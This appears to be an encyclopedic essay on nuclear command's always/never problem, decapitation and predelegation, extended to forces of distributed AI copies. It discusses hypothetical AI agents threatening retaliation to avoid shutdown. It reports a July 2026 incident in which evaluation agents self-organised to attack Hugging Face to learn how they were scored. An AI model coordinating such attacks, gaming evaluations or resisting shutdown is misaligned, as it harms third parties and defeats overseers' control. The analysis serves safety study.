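# Decapitation, delegation and the always/never problem for distributed AI copies

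## The always/never problem in nuclear command, and why AI copies raise it

The always/never problem is that a force built to retaliate after an attack must act every time its rightful leaders order it to, and must never act otherwise. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, named the problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of the American nuclear arsenal, and in an article the following winter, *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations*. The problem would also arise for a retaliatory force made up of many copies of one artificial intelligence (AI) model, especially if the copies could lose contact with whoever directs them and with each other. There is no public evidence that anyone has built such a force. Nearly everything known about the problem comes from nuclear weapons.

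### Retaliation and command

A state deters by retaliation when it convinces an adversary that the response to an attack would do too much damage for the attack to be worthwhile. The threat works only if part of the state's force could survive a first strike and respond, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, points out that much of the writing on nuclear strategy assumes this capability is easy to obtain, and that weak command arrangements undermine the assumption. Missiles that survive are of little use if nobody can order their launch. Someone must detect the attack, decide on a response and get the order to crews who can tell it from a false one. The command and control system consists of the people, procedures and communication links that do this work and look after the weapons in peacetime.

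The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter saw early on that a nuclear force built to survive an attack would be harder to keep safe. Narang and Sagan (2022) open *The Fragile Balance of Terror* with his 1958 paper on the subject. Wohlstetter argued that the two superpowers' thermonuclear arsenals did not balance each other automatically, and that the United States would have to spend heavily to be able to retaliate after a Soviet surprise attack. Higher alert, dispersal and mobility would all help. He granted that these measures would also raise the risk of an unintended war, to a smaller but still significant extent, and he called this the accident problem. For example, a bomber crew that can take off within minutes of an alarm is hard to catch on the ground, but it has only those minutes to find out if the alarm is false.

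### The two demands

Feaver turned this worry into two requirements. Leaders want high assurance that the weapons will work whenever they order it, and similar assurance that nobody will use them without their order. In *Beyond the Rubicon*, a dissertation on command in the smaller nuclear powers, Arceneaux (2019) follows Feaver in dividing these requirements into three properties. An arsenal is reliable if the weapons launch when leaders order it, safe if they do not go off by accident, and secure if nobody uses them without permission. Reliability is the "always" side of the problem, and safety and security are the "never" side.

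Reliability, safety and security fail in different ways. Reliability suffers if an attack destroys the weapons, removes the leaders or cuts their links to the force. Safety suffers from carelessness. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six nuclear weapons onto a B-52 bomber, flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana and left them unprotected on the runway for about ten hours before anyone noticed. Security suffers if a commander goes rogue and fires in defiance of national policy. A loyal commander may also fire without asking, because the enemy is about to overrun the position and the weapons will otherwise be lost. This is harder to prevent, since screening for disloyalty wouldn't catch him.

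The American government has adopted the formula as official doctrine. *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter on how it keeps the weapons under control, requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it and never detonate otherwise. The department treats the two halves as different kinds of engineering, with reliability concerned with what must work and safety with how things fail. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per event in a crash, fire or other abnormal event. These standards are strict but fairly narrow. They cover faults and accidents before the signals arrive, but not a crew that supplies the signals without permission.

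Measurement on the "always" side is also incomplete. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examined an instruction that his institute had obtained under freedom of information law from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and complete every necessary step within the time limit. It also grades the radio link between launch-control aircraft and the missile fields, with 99 per cent connectivity rated fully satisfactory and anything below 96 per cent unacceptable. But the calculation of weapon reliability leaves out the estimate for crews and messages, so Hayes concludes that the overall probability of a successful authorized launch is unknown. He suspects that the existing methods overstate how well the system would perform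 in a war. General John Hyten, who then led the command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost connectivity with the nuclear force in 27 months, and that he could not effectively explain why the system worked so well.

Specialists divide the measures that serve each side of the problem into positive and negative control. Positive control ensures that authorized use happens, for example through redundant radio links or crews with standing instructions, while negative control prevents unauthorized use, for example through coded locks or a rule that two people must be present. Arceneaux warns that writers use the terms inconsistently, and the Department of Defense uses "positive control" to mean keeping secure custody of a weapon, which is mostly negative control as defined here. The Department of Energy's term *Use Control* avoids this problem by covering both aims. It refers to systems,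 devices or procedures that allow timely authorized use while precluding or delaying unauthorized use.

### Why strengthening one side tends to weaken the other

A check on use generally works by adding a step, and every added step is one more thing that can break in a war. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose that an order to retaliate has to pass five checks, and that each check has a 90 per cent chance of still working after an attack. If the checks fail independently of each other, the order gets through with probability 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. With a single check the figure would be 90 per cent. Now take an insider who wants to launch without authority and who has a one-in-ten chance of getting past any given check. A single check lets him through one time in ten, and five independent checks let him through one time in 100,000. Whoever chooses the number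 of checks is paying for protection against misuse with lost reliability, and no number is best on both counts. (Much depends on the word "independent", which copies of a single AI model will put under strain.)

In Arceneaux's account, each layer of authentication slows the response and adds a point where an order may fail to arrive or validate. Leaders can avoid the delay by giving commanders advance permission to fire, known as predelegation, but then fewer people can stop a mistaken launch. The same tradeoff affects warhead design. Insensitive high explosive is much less likely to go off in a fire or crash, but it is heavier and bulkier than the conventional kind. According to the Department of Defense, some weapons therefore cannot use it and still meet their operational requirements.

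Still, money can improve this trade-off. In the example above, if engineers hardened each check so that it survived an attack 99 per cent of the time, an order would pass all five with a probability of about 95 per cent, and the insider's chances would be no better than before. The superpowers could afford a good deal of this hardening. In their chapter on command in Narang and Sagan's collection, Giles David Arceneaux and Feaver note that the newer nuclear states face tighter budgets, which can force them to choose between building up the arsenal and looking after it.

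Feaver's framework sorts command systems by whether they favour the "always" or the "never" side of the problem. In an assertive system, political leaders keep central control of both the decision and the weapons. This protects against accidents and unauthorized use, but makes the force slower and easier for an enemy to paralyse. In a delegative system, lower-level commanders have custody of the weapons and some freedom to decide, so the force can respond even if the capital is destroyed, but the barriers to a wrongful launch are lower. If communications fail, an assertive force will probably do nothing, while a delegative force will probably fire.

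### Delegation as a matter of timing

The division into assertive and delegative systems has a weakness. Nobody can fire a missile from a president's desk, so at some point the people who physically hold the weapon must be able to use it. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications), concludes from this that every nuclear state delegates sooner or later, and that the useful question is when. He uses "delegation" to mean the ability to use a weapon, whatever the rules say about authority. A submarine crew with everything it needs to launch has that ability, even under strict orders to wait.

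Narang then orders states by when they cede the ability to fire. Some do so in peacetime. The United States did this for much of its force during the Cold War, and British missile submarines still carry all the information needed for a launch. A state might do this because it trusts its people and procedures, or because it does not expect its poor communications to survive the first shots. He thinks Pakistan and North Korea probably hold their weapons tightly in peacetime and would release them early in a crisis. Israel in the 1970s and South Africa in the 1980s planned to reveal or test a weapon while losing a war, hoping to draw in American help, and might never have given ordinary military units the ability to fire. China appears to wait longest, until after it has absorbed a nuclear attack. He adds that the timing can vary within one state, since a submarine at sea may have the ability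 to fire while land-based missiles stay under central control.

His description of Pakistan shows what an early release could mean. Once short-range missile batteries have left their depots and cannot reach the national command, each brigadier with a battery has to judge for himself whether the Indian advance threatens the state's existence, so the country has perhaps ten red lines instead of one.

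Arceneaux turns a similar idea into a three-class typology. He keeps Feaver's two labels and adds a third, conditional control, for states that centralize control in peacetime and decentralize it early in a crisis. He classifies states by who may order nuclear use, whether crews store weapons assembled or in parts, and what locks the weapons carry.

| System | When lower-level units gain the ability to fire | Technical locks | Main danger |
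|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Absent or minimal | Accidental or unauthorized use |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Possible to bypass | Unintended escalation |
| Assertive | Late in a crisis | Extensive | Decapitation |

Arceneaux's later essay gives good reasons to doubt that conditional control is a sensible compromise. Getting the weapons ready may look to the other side like preparation for an attack. It also brings military commanders into the decision just when political leaders may want to calm things down. The handover happens as information is getting worse, so the people who have just gained the ability to fire are also the most likely to misread the situation. Arceneaux classes Russia and North Korea as states with conditional control. He considers assertive control the least dangerous for crisis stability, though a state that adopts it accepts a higher risk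 of being unable to answer an attack.

The concepts are better supported than the classification of particular countries. Feaver's 1992/93 article was openly deductive because reliable data on the newer nuclear states were scarce. Arceneaux later improved the evidence by interviewing political and military figures from India, Pakistan and South Africa. But command arrangements are among a state's best-kept secrets, and Narang presents several of his classifications as hypotheses. There is little dispute about the central point, and Feaver co-wrote the chapter in Narang and Sagan that restates his framework in terms of timing.

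### From officers to copies

Today's AI models are large files of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. To run a model, a computer loads the file and applies it to an input. A *copy* is one running instance of a model. Copies share the same weights, but each has its own context (the material it is currently working from), memory and inputs. The *coordinator* is the person, institution or process that gives copies orders, shared information or permission to act. A *retaliator* is any agent whose task is to strike back after an attack, whether for a state, a firm or its own ends. A missile crew is a retaliator, and a copy with the same task would be one too.

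Nuclear command has always relied on people in this role, and many of its safeguards depend on facts about people. The Department of Defense screens each person who works near the weapons with a background investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, and keeps evaluating them for as long as they hold the post. Its two-person rule requires two certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon. These rules are based on the assumption that people differ, so that one may be unfit while another is sound, and a colleague will notice the other's mistakes.

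Because copies have identical weights, a developer could screen them all by running one through thousands of simulated crises, which no service can do with an officer. The results would apply to every copy, at least for inputs like those in the tests. Any flaw the tests missed would also be in every copy, so a second copy would be a poor substitute for a second person. The tests are reassuring only to the extent that they resemble a real nuclear decapitation, and no state has ever been through one.

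Training an officer takes years, while starting another AI copy takes suitable hardware and the time to move and load a file. A coordinator who lost half of the copies in an attack might be able to replace them within hours, which helps the "always" side. But the scarcity of warheads and trained crews keeps a nuclear force from growing by accident, and that limit is much weaker for software. A mistaken instruction or an intruder could leave more retaliators running than anyone had authorized.

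A coordinator can also send every copy exactly the same instruction, whereas orders that pass through a chain of officers may be shortened, given new emphasis or altered by mistake. The copies may still act differently, because each responds to the order together with everything else in its context, and copies that have been watching different parts of the world will have different contexts.

The last difference has to do with memory. Two copies may have exactly the same information when they lose contact, but they share no memory after that, and each learns only what reaches it. If an order to stand down reaches one copy and not another, the second cannot learn of it from the weights they share. Officers are in the same position, but nobody mistakes two officers for one person. A thousand copies of one model are easier to mistake for a single mind, which they are not during a break in communications.

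Narang's distinction between ability and authority applies almost unchanged to copies. A copy that has lost contact can retaliate only if it already has the access, credentials and equipment to do so. A coordinator who wants retaliation to survive isolation must therefore hand over the ability beforehand, and must again decide when. Narang's point about ten brigadiers with ten red lines also applies. Copies with identical weights would apply the same standard, but to different evidence, so a copy whose sensors showed an advancing enemy could retaliate while its neighbour held back. This is a deduction from how such models run, and nobody has observed it in a retaliatory force.

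### A force that serves people, and agents that serve themselves

AI copies could take the place of the missile crew in two different situations. In the first, a state or a firm runs the copies. A state might want them for military retaliation, and a firm for something far smaller, such as a counter-attack on the computers of whoever broke into its network. In both cases the coordinator acts for a human institution, "authorized" has its usual meaning, and the pressing question is how much of the decision people keep.

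Each American nuclear warhead contains switches that stay open, blocking the firing circuit, until the right signal arrives. According to the Department of Defense, the signal that represents human intent cannot be stored in the weapon, and a human must enter it. If an AI copy entered the signal, every component would work as designed, but the safeguard would no longer serve its purpose, because the signal would show only that some process had produced the correct code, not that a person meant the weapon to detonate.

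Even when humans keep command, AI in nuclear systems is hard to assess. American nuclear command is moving towards AI-enabled communications and control, and Hayes argues that this calls for measures missing from the current instruction, including measures of algorithm reliability and performance under cyber attack. The updated assessment methods remain opaque to outsiders. This suggests that the tools for deciding whether AI copies could be trusted with the power to retaliate are not public, though the changes Hayes discusses would not give copies that power.

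In the other situation, AI agents threaten retaliation for their own ends, for example to deter people from shutting them down. This is hypothetical, and no AI collective is known to have had a retaliatory mission of its own. Nuclear doctrine can define authorized use by reference to a president or a command authority. Agents acting for themselves would answer to no one outside the group, and their coordinator might be another copy or just a rule that they all carry. "Always" and "never" would then describe how faithfully the group kept to its own plan. The people under threat would much rather that no such force existed, but if one did, they would still have a strong interest in it keeping to "never", just as Americans in the Cold War had good reason to care whether a Soviet officer could fire on his own.

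## What counts as decapitation for a distributed AI agent

In the early 1980s, several American analysts warned that a small Soviet strike could leave most American nuclear weapons intact but nobody able to order their use. The political scientist John Steinbruner published the article *Nuclear Decapitation* in the winter of 1981–82, and Paul Bracken followed in 1983 with a book on nuclear command. Secrecy surrounded the subject, but the Nautilus Institute, in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, considers Bracken's treatment of the basic issues credible.

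### A few dozen warheads against thousands

Bruce Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, estimates that a few dozen warheads aimed at the right command posts and communication links could have crippled American command at a time when thousands of weapons stood ready to fire. Blair had been a launch officer in an underground missile post in Montana and a support officer for Looking Glass, a fleet of aircraft that took turns circling over the country with a general on board, ready to command the nuclear force if the command posts on the ground failed.

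Launch crews rehearsed retaliation hundreds of times in exercises that assumed communications would keep working, but according to Blair, the crews did not believe this. Most of the high-level command posts had little chance of surviving. The Looking Glass aircraft had a better chance, but its most reliable radios were short-range, and studies predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would, within minutes, leave the pilot unable to steer. (Engineers have since protected the electronics of command aircraft.) In his 1985 book, *Strategic Command and Control*, Blair concluded that the command system was too weak for effective retaliation and that its weakness invited a Soviet first strike. He wanted quick repairs to keep the system from collapsing. In the longer term, he wanted the United States to delay any retaliatory strike by at least 24 hours, which would require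 a command system that lasted that long.

Ashton Carter, who later became Secretary of Defense, was less sure. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, Carter (1985) lists the fear that a decapitated United States could not retaliate as one of several "alarming possibilities" raised by analysts. He thought engineers could make disruption difficult, slow and above all uncertain for an attacker. He saw no fundamental reason, for instance, why the links to submarines should be less reliable after an attack than the links to land-based missiles. But he thought no amount of money would make the outcome predictable.

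Neither man could test his view. Blair's "few dozen" is an informed judgement about how many points in the network mattered, and he repeats it in an essay that argues for abolishing nuclear weapons. The government took the danger seriously. Edelman (2026), a former Pentagon official, writes in the history and policy study *The Three-Body Problem* that President Reagan watched an exercise in March 1982 in which red dots marking Soviet strikes spread across a map of the United States. His staff then formed several teams, each made up of a cabinet secretary and experienced officials, and planned to send them to separate secret locations in a crisis so that at least one possible successor would survive.

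Edelman believes that Chinese and Russian weapons programmes have revived the danger of decapitation. He describes an attack that would try to kill the president and the designated successors, and damage the command system enough to prevent retaliation. This description is useful for AI because it includes the links in the command system as well as the people. Software has no leader who can be killed, and its coordinator may be a process that can run on any suitable machine.

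### What a head does

The head of a command system does several jobs. CSIS, a research institute in Washington, lists the five that the American government assigned to nuclear command in 2018: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, convening decision-makers, receiving the president's orders, and directing the forces. For AI copies, it is more convenient to sort the work into four functions.

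*Authority* is whatever makes an act permitted and possible, such as an order, a code or a login. *Shared information* is the common picture of what has happened and which orders are in force. *Allocation* is the assignment of tasks to copies, so that they don't duplicate one job while leaving another undone. *Succession* is the rule for replacing whoever performs the other three. It is not on the government's list of five. American law sets the line of presidential succession, but Carter notes that the practical arrangements for keeping an authorized commander alive in a nuclear war are top secret.

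One person or machine doesn't have to perform all four, and nuclear command already divides them. The American president has the authority to order a launch, but Blair points out that the military has always held the launch authorization codes. Killing the president would therefore remove the person with the right to decide but leave the codes with the military.

Authority also includes the power to call a force off. Carter noticed that if American plans to attack the Soviet leadership succeeded, nobody would be left in Moscow to help end the war. Similarly, an attack on the coordinator of AI copies could leave nobody able to stop the copies already at work, although those waiting for an order to begin would stay idle.

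There is no established definition of decapitation for AI copies, but Edelman's description of the nuclear version adapts fairly easily. An attack decapitates a group of copies, with respect to a particular task, if three conditions hold:

1. Enough copies survive to carry out the task.
2. The attack has cost the group a directing function that the task requires.
3. The group cannot restore that function before the task's deadline.

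If too few copies survive, the attacker has destroyed the force, not decapitated it. The deadline matters because some forces can wait longer than others. Blair expects the American command network to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, while missile submarines could last for days, weeks or months. If the government needed two days to rebuild a working link, the submarines could still retaliate on the third day, but the land-based missiles, which Soviet warheads could reach in about half an hour, would be gone. For the purpose of retaliation, the strike on Washington would have decapitated the land-based missiles but not the submarines.

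### One set of keys, and a coordinator that restarts

Suppose a thousand copies of an agent all have the complete plan, but only one has the credentials needed to act on it. If an attacker shuts down that copy, the other 999 still have the plan but can't carry it out. The agent is decapitated until another copy obtains the credentials.

As the example shows, any copy can take over planning or task allocation, because identical weights give it the same skills as the copy that did the work before. But no copy can regenerate credentials, recent orders or a record of the crisis from its weights, so an attacker would need to remove those.

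Suppose an attack destroys the machine running the coordinator, and ten minutes later a backup starts the same model on a machine in another city. If the task allows an hour, the attack has not decapitated the group in any sense that matters, because coordination resumed in time.

The new coordinator has the old one's weights but only the memory that was saved before the attack. If the last save was twenty minutes earlier, the new coordinator has no record of the orders given since then, which may have included an order to stand down. The copies also need a way to verify the new coordinator, so that they accept its authority and an attacker can't easily hijack them by claiming to be the successor. Reagan's planners faced a version of this problem too, since having several hidden teams makes it more likely that a successor survives, but also that two of them try to take charge.

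### Elections and split-brain

Engineers who run large databases have dealt with replaceable leaders for decades. They keep the same records on several machines and let one machine lead, so that all changes happen in one order. In a common design, the leader sends a short signal at regular intervals. If another machine receives nothing for a set time, it proposes itself as leader for a new, numbered term and asks the rest for votes. Each machine votes once per term. To win, a candidate needs votes from more than half of the machines, and those that do not answer still count toward the total.

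Electing a leader requires a majority, or quorum, because a break in communication, called a partition, can leave separate groups running. Suppose a broken link divides five copies into a group of three and a group of two. Without a majority rule, each group could assume the other had failed and elect its own leader, which engineers call split-brain. With the rule, only the group of three can elect a leader. Any two majorities of the same five copies share at least one member, and each member votes only once per term, so no term can have two leaders.

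If a group splits in two and each half has a leader, the credentials and enough copies for the task, neither half is decapitated. The group as a whole now has two leaders and no longer makes a single decision. This condition, called split-brain, is mainly a failure on the "never" side of the problem, because one half might retaliate while the other is arranging a ceasefire, or both might retaliate when the coordinator had wanted one response.

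A majority rule moves the failure to the "always" side. The two copies in the smaller group may have the plan, the credentials and good evidence of an attack, but they aren't allowed to act, so their own rule has decapitated them. If the network breaks into groups of two, two and one, no group has a majority and all five copies stop. An attacker who understands the rule can therefore stop every copy without finding the leader, by cutting the network into groups too small to have a majority.

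Whether a quorum is worth having depends on how severe the attack is. Suppose that five machines can each act as coordinator and that each has an independent 90 per cent chance of staying in contact after an attack. At least three, enough for a quorum, stay in contact about 99 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a single coordinator. But if a more severe attack cuts each machine's chance to 40 per cent, at least three stay in contact only about 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than relying on one coordinator. Quorums therefore work worst after heavy attacks, which are the ones a retaliator is meant to answer.

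AI copies add two difficulties. A database has a known list of members, but new copies are easy to start. If each half of a divided group could launch copies and count them as voters, both halves could reach a "majority". The members therefore have to fix the list before the break and allow only a majority of that list to change it. The second difficulty is that a deposed leader cut off by the break doesn't know about the election. In a database, the storage machines refuse any command that carries an old term number, but the target of a retaliatory strike can't refuse an outdated command. Unless the weapon or computer account that the copies use checks the term number itself, an outdated leader can still do serious damage.

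### A coordinator that has gone silent

In the last case, the coordinator is alive but no message arrives. If it could send one but has chosen not to, the group has not been decapitated. The coordinator may have concluded, for example, that an alarm was false and no order was needed. If jamming blocks its messages, the group has lost the coordinator's function even though nothing is broken. Carter lists jamming, forged messages and disturbances of the upper atmosphere, along with physical destruction, among the threats to strategic communications.

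Whether a decapitation has occurred may depend on facts that the copies cannot observe. Computer scientists call a network *asynchronous* if there is no upper limit on how long a message may take or how slowly a machine may run. If a copy in such a network has heard nothing from its coordinator since noon, the coordinator may have crashed then, or it may be working normally while all its messages since noon are delayed. Until a message arrives, the copy receives the same inputs in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. If it declares the coordinator dead at one o'clock, it may be wrong, but if it waits until it is certain and the coordinator has crashed, it will wait forever.

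Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson based a famous theorem on this ambiguity in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). Suppose that several machines must agree on one of two answers, such as "keep the coordinator" or "replace it". If even one machine may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the others will agree in an asynchronous network, where delays have no fixed limit. The proof first shows that at least one starting position leaves both answers possible. It then shows that an unlucky pattern of delays can lead from any such position to another. Any step that would settle the question depends on some machine, and the others cannot tell whether that machine has crashed or is merely slow. These delays can continue forever, so the machines may never decide.

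Under the theorem, well-designed procedures can still prevent the machines from settling on conflicting answers, however long the delays last, but no procedure can also guarantee that they finish. A designer can therefore guarantee that a divided group never acts on two contradictory decisions, but cannot also guarantee that it always decides in time.

In practice engineers assume that long delays are rare and set a time limit. Suppose harmless interruptions happen ten times a year and last five minutes on average, with longer ones exponentially rarer. A copy that gives up after ten minutes will wrongly declare the coordinator dead more than once a year. A copy that waits half an hour will make this mistake about once in 40 years, but an intercontinental missile could arrive in roughly that time. The calculation also assumes ordinary conditions. Carter describes how nuclear explosions can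 black out high-frequency radio for long periods, so silences would be longest in conditions for which nobody has data.

Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), worked out how good such guesses need to be. A failure detector gives each machine a list of the others that it suspects of having crashed, and the list may be wrong. They showed that agreement is possible if a majority of the machines keep working and the detector meets two conditions. Every crashed machine must eventually be suspected permanently, and from some moment on, there must be at least one working machine that no machine suspects. Before that moment, the detector can make any number of mistakes. The machines don't need to detect when that moment arrives.

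This result works well for databases, because machines that replace a healthy leader by mistake lose only a few seconds and hold another election. Retaliation cannot be undone, and a detector that is only *eventually* right could trigger it by mistake before becoming reliable. A group of copies could therefore safely use an unreliable detector to choose a new coordinator, but it would need much stronger evidence than silence before treating the loss of the old one as an attack.

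### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

Nobody has observed a retaliatory AI force lose its leader, but there is one large case of AI agents organising themselves without an appointed one. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI ran a security evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them began to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal research model, so most were copies with the same weights and different contexts. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' main aim was to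 learn how the evaluation scored their work, and they had no retaliatory mission.

Coordinators emerged within a day. While still running, the agent that had started the main exchange of messages willingly handed over to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and passed on its notes. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those made while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. When the attack on Hugging Face became the main activity, different agents took over most of the direction, again without any formal election.

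Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active during the attack quickly took part. This doesn't show that they were obeying a head, because they had similar problems, read the same messages and mostly ran on the same weights, any of which could have led them to the same choice. One OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

Authority was much weaker than allocation. The agents developed conventions that let one of them own a shared resource, ask the others to hold off, or veto a proposal. These often worked, but they depended on agents choosing to respect them. In one case, an agent announced a high-stakes step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. In another, an agent found that somebody had changed shared material despite its request to hold off.

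One episode closely resembles the textbook problem of the silent coordinator. A team had agreed that only one agent, the owner, could write to a shared resource. The resource disappeared, and the owner did not respond. A teammate that had kept its own copy weighed whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the resource missing. It looked at how long an earlier agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the resource. Then the owner came back, thanked the teammate for taking over and stopped making changes itself. The mistaken suspicion that the owner was gone did no harm, but only because the restoration was easy to tolerate and the returning owner gave way.

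The agents also had trouble recognising each other. On 13 July one reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Agents started signing messages with cryptographic keys because of concern about impersonation. By the end of that day at least 19 agents had published keys, and together they had sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that a message came from whoever had first claimed a name, but nothing established that the first claim was genuine. At least one agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

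Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including every central coordinator of the attack that Wijk and colleagues identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Many ordinary participants stopped along with the coordinators, so this should not be counted as a decapitation. The investigators also attribute the decline partly to the attack having turned up little that served the agents' purpose. They think some unexpected external process probably ended the runs, and there is no sign that it singled out the coordinators. A proper test of decapitation would remove only the coordinators and leave the other agents running.

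The investigators also had far too many messages and transcripts to read, though they had most of the relevant ones, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. They warn that this analysis may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. The observation about signatures is one of the more reliable ones, because the investigators could count the signed messages directly. After 13 July, a later set of agents came across the old messages and began signing their own, so some of the group's shared information outlasted the coordinators of the attack.

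## Delegating authority before contact is lost

A coordinator can prepare for decapitation by predelegating, which means granting authority in advance for use if stated conditions arise and nobody can reach the coordinator. The practice is much older than nuclear weapons, as Feaver and Geers (2017) point out in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a chapter comparing nuclear and cyber command. Before radio, naval commanders sailed with written orders for the situations their governments could foresee.

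Predelegation is narrower than succession, because a successor takes over the whole office, whereas an officer with predelegated authority may take only one kind of action in one kind of emergency. Feaver and Geers prefer it to letting command pass automatically down the ranks, partly because it has a stronger legal basis and partly because it avoids the problem of "multiple presidents", the same risk of rival successors that Reagan's hidden teams created.

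Whoever delegates authority in advance has to decide who may act, what event triggers the permission, what response it covers, how long it lasts and how the superior can call the response off. Unlike a recall, expiry doesn't depend on a message getting through.

The superior has to hand over ability, in Narang's sense, along with authority. If a weapon has a permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps it unusable until someone enters the right code, the officer needs the code as well as the permission. Feaver and Geers conclude that he must already have everything he needs to give a launch order that his subordinates will accept as genuine. But then he can give the same order when the conditions have not been met, and nobody below him could tell the difference. The conditions limit his authority but not his ability, so the arrangement depends on his integrity.

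AI copies would be in the same position. A login that works after the coordinator is gone also works while the coordinator is still there. A copy that held it could strike too early, without breaking into anything, if it wrongly concluded that the conditions for striking had been met.

### Eisenhower's instructions, 1957 to 1960

President Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear air-defence weapons in April 1956. In May 1957 he approved a broader grant, which also covered attacks from the sea, attacks on American forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. The broader grant had no effect until officials wrote detailed instructions that he accepted, which took more than two years. Burr (2001) published much of the final text in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, eight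 years after the National Security Archive, a research group that gets government records released, first requested it.

Eisenhower wanted few people to hold this authority. In June 1958 he said that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. These commanders included the heads of the European and Atlantic commands and of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. According to the National Security Archive, he did not want them to pass the authority down, for example to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

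The permission applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the President or whoever was acting for him. Minor incidents did not count. For forces abroad, according to the National Security Archive's summary, Soviet or Chinese forces had to attack major American forces with the evident intention of making them militarily ineffective. Burr notes that the commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear weapons even if Soviet troops had overrun the Americans in West Germany by conventional means alone.

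The Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up a separate order for each commander. The order to the head of Strategic Air Command, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, set two conditions for retaliation. Procedures approved by the President had to confirm that a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, and communication with the Joint Chiefs had to be impossible. The authority would last only until somebody could reach the President or his stand-in. The commander also had to ensure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation", a phrase that Burr traces to Eisenhower's efforts to tighten the wording.

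How a commander should interpret silence was a harder question. In *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs ordered the commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use them all. He could assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communication was impossible. Censors have cut much of the text surrounding this instruction. Trying every channel makes a mistake less likely, but a coordinator's silence remains ambiguous because one disturbance of the upper atmosphere could affect several radio channels at once.

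In the same order, the Joint Chiefs also considered how to stop an attack, and required the commander to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. Recall was possible because a bomber takes hours to arrive and its crew can listen to the radio on the way, whereas a ballistic missile could not be recalled.

Bundy's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, written for President Johnson in September 1964, explains how the permitted response depended on the type of attack. By then Johnson had approved updated instructions, which he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. They gave commanders the most freedom where a mistake would kill the fewest civilians. If bombers or missile-firing submarines threatened the United States, commanders could use nuclear weapons against military targets in the air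 or at sea without contacting the President, provided the delay would have made it impossible to stop the attack. After a major assault on American forces abroad, a commander had to make every effort to reach the President consistent with preserving his command, and he could strike the hostile forces but not the Soviet Union itself. Commanders could launch a strategic attack on the Soviet Union only in response to a nuclear attack on the United States, and only after making every effort to reach the President.

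### The cases nobody had written down

Eisenhower doubted that any text could cover what might happen. The *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records a White House meeting in December 1958 at which he asked his officials to imagine that an enemy submarine had fired two torpedoes into an American aircraft carrier, and to consider whether the commander would decide he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He said there was "an infinite variety of conditions possible". He also brought up the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937. That attack on part of an American force was the kind of incident he did not want to grow into a major war.

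Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, answered that the draft set out only principles, and that the separate orders to each commander would deal with such contingencies. Eisenhower did not pursue the subject, but he kept the draft for further study instead of signing it.

More detail did not always help. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, Lay (1958), the executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed an earlier draft. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital military threat, but one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether a Middle Eastern country might also attack American forces during a war in its own region. He also noted that permission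 to hit attacking forces inside Soviet or Chinese territory, which the draft called defence, might amount to retaliation once long-range weapons were involved.

An earlier draft, from February 1957, was at least meant to limit the damage from a bad decision. The President and the Bomb summarises it under the title *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*. Commanders could use no more weapons, and no larger ones, than the military targets required, and had to report their use to the President immediately.

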